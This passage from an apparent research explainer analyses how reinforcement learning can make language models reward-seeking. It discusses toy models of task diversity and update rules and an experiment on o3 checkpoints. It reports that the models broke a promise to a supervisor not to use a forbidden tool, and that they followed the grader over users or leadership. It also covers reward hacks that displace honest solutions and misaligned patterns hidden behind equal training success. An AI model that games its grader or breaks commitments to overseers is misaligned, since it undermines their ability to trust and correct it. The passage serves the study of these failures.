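Adding tasks favors a habit of thinking about reward over task-specific skills if the habit carries over from one task to another and the skills do not, because every task then reinforces the habit. In the toy model, enough additional tasks can make up for a lower starting probability. The post's log-log plot of the number of tasks required against that probability is close to a straight line.

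As a simplified example, suppose that reward-seeking earns 0.1 more reward on average for the first 100 units of training, until the task-specific skill catches up. Under the natural gradient, training on one task multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A habit that starts in one in a thousand rollouts ends up in 96% of them, but one that starts in one in a million reaches only 2%. With two tasks and perfect transfer of the habit between them, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, and the rarer habit reaches 99.8%.

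The ordinary gradient requires far more tasks because it reinforces rare habits only weakly. By the same calculation, a habit that starts at one in a thousand takes about 100 tasks to reach 50%, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 100,000. Plotted on logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line, like the one in the post. The predicted effect of diversity therefore depends heavily on the update rule.

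The post also simulated up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another. More diversity again favored reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking was an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills. These are strong assumptions. The toy model also assumes that thinking about reward has no downside, and a commenter objected that such thinking would not be worthwhile if it only drew on skills the language model already had. But the toy model also omits any benefit that reward-seeking rollouts would get from task-specific practice, and this benefit would help reward-seeking spread. The post proposes measuring these quantities in small language models and offers its conclusion as a hypothesis.

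### Evidence from the training of o3

When the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that pursues reward is hard to tell apart from one that follows their intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training, and trained copies on thousands of invented documents. They taught some copies that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught others the reverse.

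In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

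The results are evidence against confidently expecting reward to play little part in a trained model's decisions. They fit Turner's account of the mechanism better, since a pretrained model can already think about graders and training can strengthen those thoughts. OpenAI had earlier reported that explicit reasoning about reward increased during this run while successful reward hacking stayed very rare, so frequent successful hacks were evidently not necessary for the increase.

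The experiment does not show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, since the measure treats both alike. It also does not test the effect of diversity, because the researchers did not vary the number of training tasks.

### Where the predictions differ

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe an update. Turner says reward "chisels" computations into a network, while others say training selects the rollouts with high reward. Both describe the same product of advantage and score function, so they imply the same change in the parameters.

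A commenter who had taught policy gradient methods blamed the confusion on three similar phrases. Training can *optimize* a policy for reward without making it *optimal* for reward, and neither means that the policy itself is *optimizing* for reward. In the three-action example, the ordinary gradient optimized the policy for reward, yet the policy mostly picked B for much of training. The policy was also just a table of three logits, so it was not itself optimizing for anything.

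The predictions differ when people use the best possible policy to infer which one training will produce. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can fail a task, solve it honestly or hack it. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 because some problems are too hard, while the hack always earns 1. Under exact updates, the model always ends up hacking, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first.

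That delay can be very long. Suppose the model already solves the task honestly almost every time and hacks once in 10,000 attempts. At a learning rate of 1, the ordinary gradient takes about 25,000 units of time to make the hack as common as the honest solution, while the natural gradient takes about 46. Someone who looks only at the rewards would predict hacking in both cases, but someone who follows the updates would predict honest behavior from a run of moderate length with the ordinary gradient.

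Early luck also mattered when Geodesic used small groups and large steps. Some runs from the same starting point settled on the hack and others on the honest solution. A lack of exploration protects well only against much rarer behavior. If a particular hack had a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's run, it would have appeared about 530 times. At one in a billion per answer, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all.

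Rewards also don't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behavior in training. Geodesic modeled this with an aligned and a misaligned pattern that succeed equally often on training tasks but act differently elsewhere. Unlike Alice and Bob, the two patterns earn the same reward in training, so whichever was more common at the start became even more common. Success rates during training looked the same in every run, so they didn't show which pattern had become dominant.

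Penalizing a hack early in training would test path dependence more directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same final reward function, but penalize a crude hack in only one of them for the first few hundred steps. If selection pressure and the original model's priors largely determine the outcome, both copies should eventually learn a subtler version of the hack. The penalized copy should instead keep avoiding the hack, including the subtler version, long after the penalty ends if early updates can prevent the model from later learning whole types of behavior.
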